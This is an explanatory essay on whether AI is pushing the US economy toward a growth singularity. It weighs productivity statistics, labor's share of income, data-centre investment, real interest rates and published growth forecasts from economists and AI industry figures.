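*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, works out what national statistics should look like if an economy were heading for a singularity. If increasingly cheap computing can easily replace human work, productivity should grow faster and faster, the owners of machines should receive a rising share of income, and the stock of capital should grow faster than output. Consumers should also spend a growing share of their money on information products as these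 become cheaper.

He concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income had been rising, but most of the other signs were missing.

Productivity growth still shows no acceleration. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the long-run growth rate of income per person.

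The income test looks more favourable. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of all US income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). But the other half includes the earnings of self-employed people, some taxes and an allowance for worn-out capital, as well as income from machines. Profits can also rise without automation, for example when companies face less competition.

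In Nordhaus's theory, labor's share of income should fall as productivity growth rises, because machines that replace workers on a large scale should also raise output per hour. A falling labor share with ordinary productivity growth is therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. The tests are better for checking present conditions than for long-range forecasting, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation growth stays near 2% for decades before eventually exploding.

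### Building AI and using it

AI can raise output before anyone finds a productive use for it, because building a data centre counts as investment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, domestic output rises by $30 million, because imports don't count towards it.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, made this calculation for the whole country in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%, which the economy normally adds in less than four months at 2% growth.

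Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". Such gains need to be distinguished from spending on building AI, because the construction boom would look the same if AI later proved disappointing. An industrial explosion would also begin with heavy investment, but the new capital would then have to help produce more capital. So far, the new capital is mostly computers that answer questions and write code.

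### What interest rates should do

An acceleration might show up in financial markets before it shows up in output statistics. Someone who earns $50,000 today and expects to earn $310,000 in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, interest rates would have to be much higher to persuade anyone to postpone spending.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish develop this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, using real rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Fear of human extinction would also raise these rates, since people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save. Using data from many countries, they find that long-term real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth.

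A simple version of the theory shows how strong the signal should be. Suppose people value a reward next year 1% less than the same reward today, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Suppose also that growth over the next ten years will be either 2% or 20% a year, and that everyone shares in it equally.

| Chance of a decade of 20% growth | Real interest rate on a ten-year loan |
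|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 21% |

If investors were fairly confident of explosive growth, the effect on interest rates would be hard to miss. The effect of their expecting a 10% chance of it would be much harder to see, because government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move rates by a percentage point.

In late 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2% a year above inflation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, looks more directly at how markets react to AI. It finds that long-term US interest rates typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes.

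The theory assumes that bondholders expect to share in the growth, but workers who think AI will take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Low rates reflect only what investors believe, and investors may not have thought much about AI. These figures also predate the proofs of autumn 2026.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

Published forecasts range from almost no effect on growth to 20% a year, partly because they measure different things.

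| Forecast | Date | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | AI's effect on US total factor productivity (TFP) | At most 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | AI's effect on productivity growth | 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for ten years |
| Professional forecasters (median) | early 2026 | US productivity growth from all causes | 1.8% a year for ten years |
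| Amodei | 2024 | Output growth in developing countries, as a best case | 20% a year |

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and save about 14.4% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives his figure of 0.66%. That share of tasks is small because he assumed that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks and would be profitable for less than a quarter of those.

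Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth* bases its higher range on the productivity gains from electricity and computers. Aghion and Bunel also applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a middle estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. So these economists disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save.

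Changing those numbers alone can't produce explosive growth. If AI halved the cost of every task in the economy, productivity would rise by about 50% under Acemoglu's formula, or 4% a year over a decade. The formula leaves out AI that makes discoveries and machines that build more machines.

Amodei of Anthropic assumes much more capable AI and faster discovery. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines millions of AI systems that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and that also help governments make better economic decisions. He calls 20% growth in developing countries a dream scenario, and part of that growth would come from catching up with richer countries.

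Forecasters have recently underestimated what AI can do. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of mathematics' Millennium problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050. These misses are a good reason to doubt Acemoglu's 4.6%, which he estimated when AI was far less capable, but a much weaker reason to expect 20% growth, because the forecasters misjudged how soon AI could solve a problem, not how much the economy would gain from the solution.
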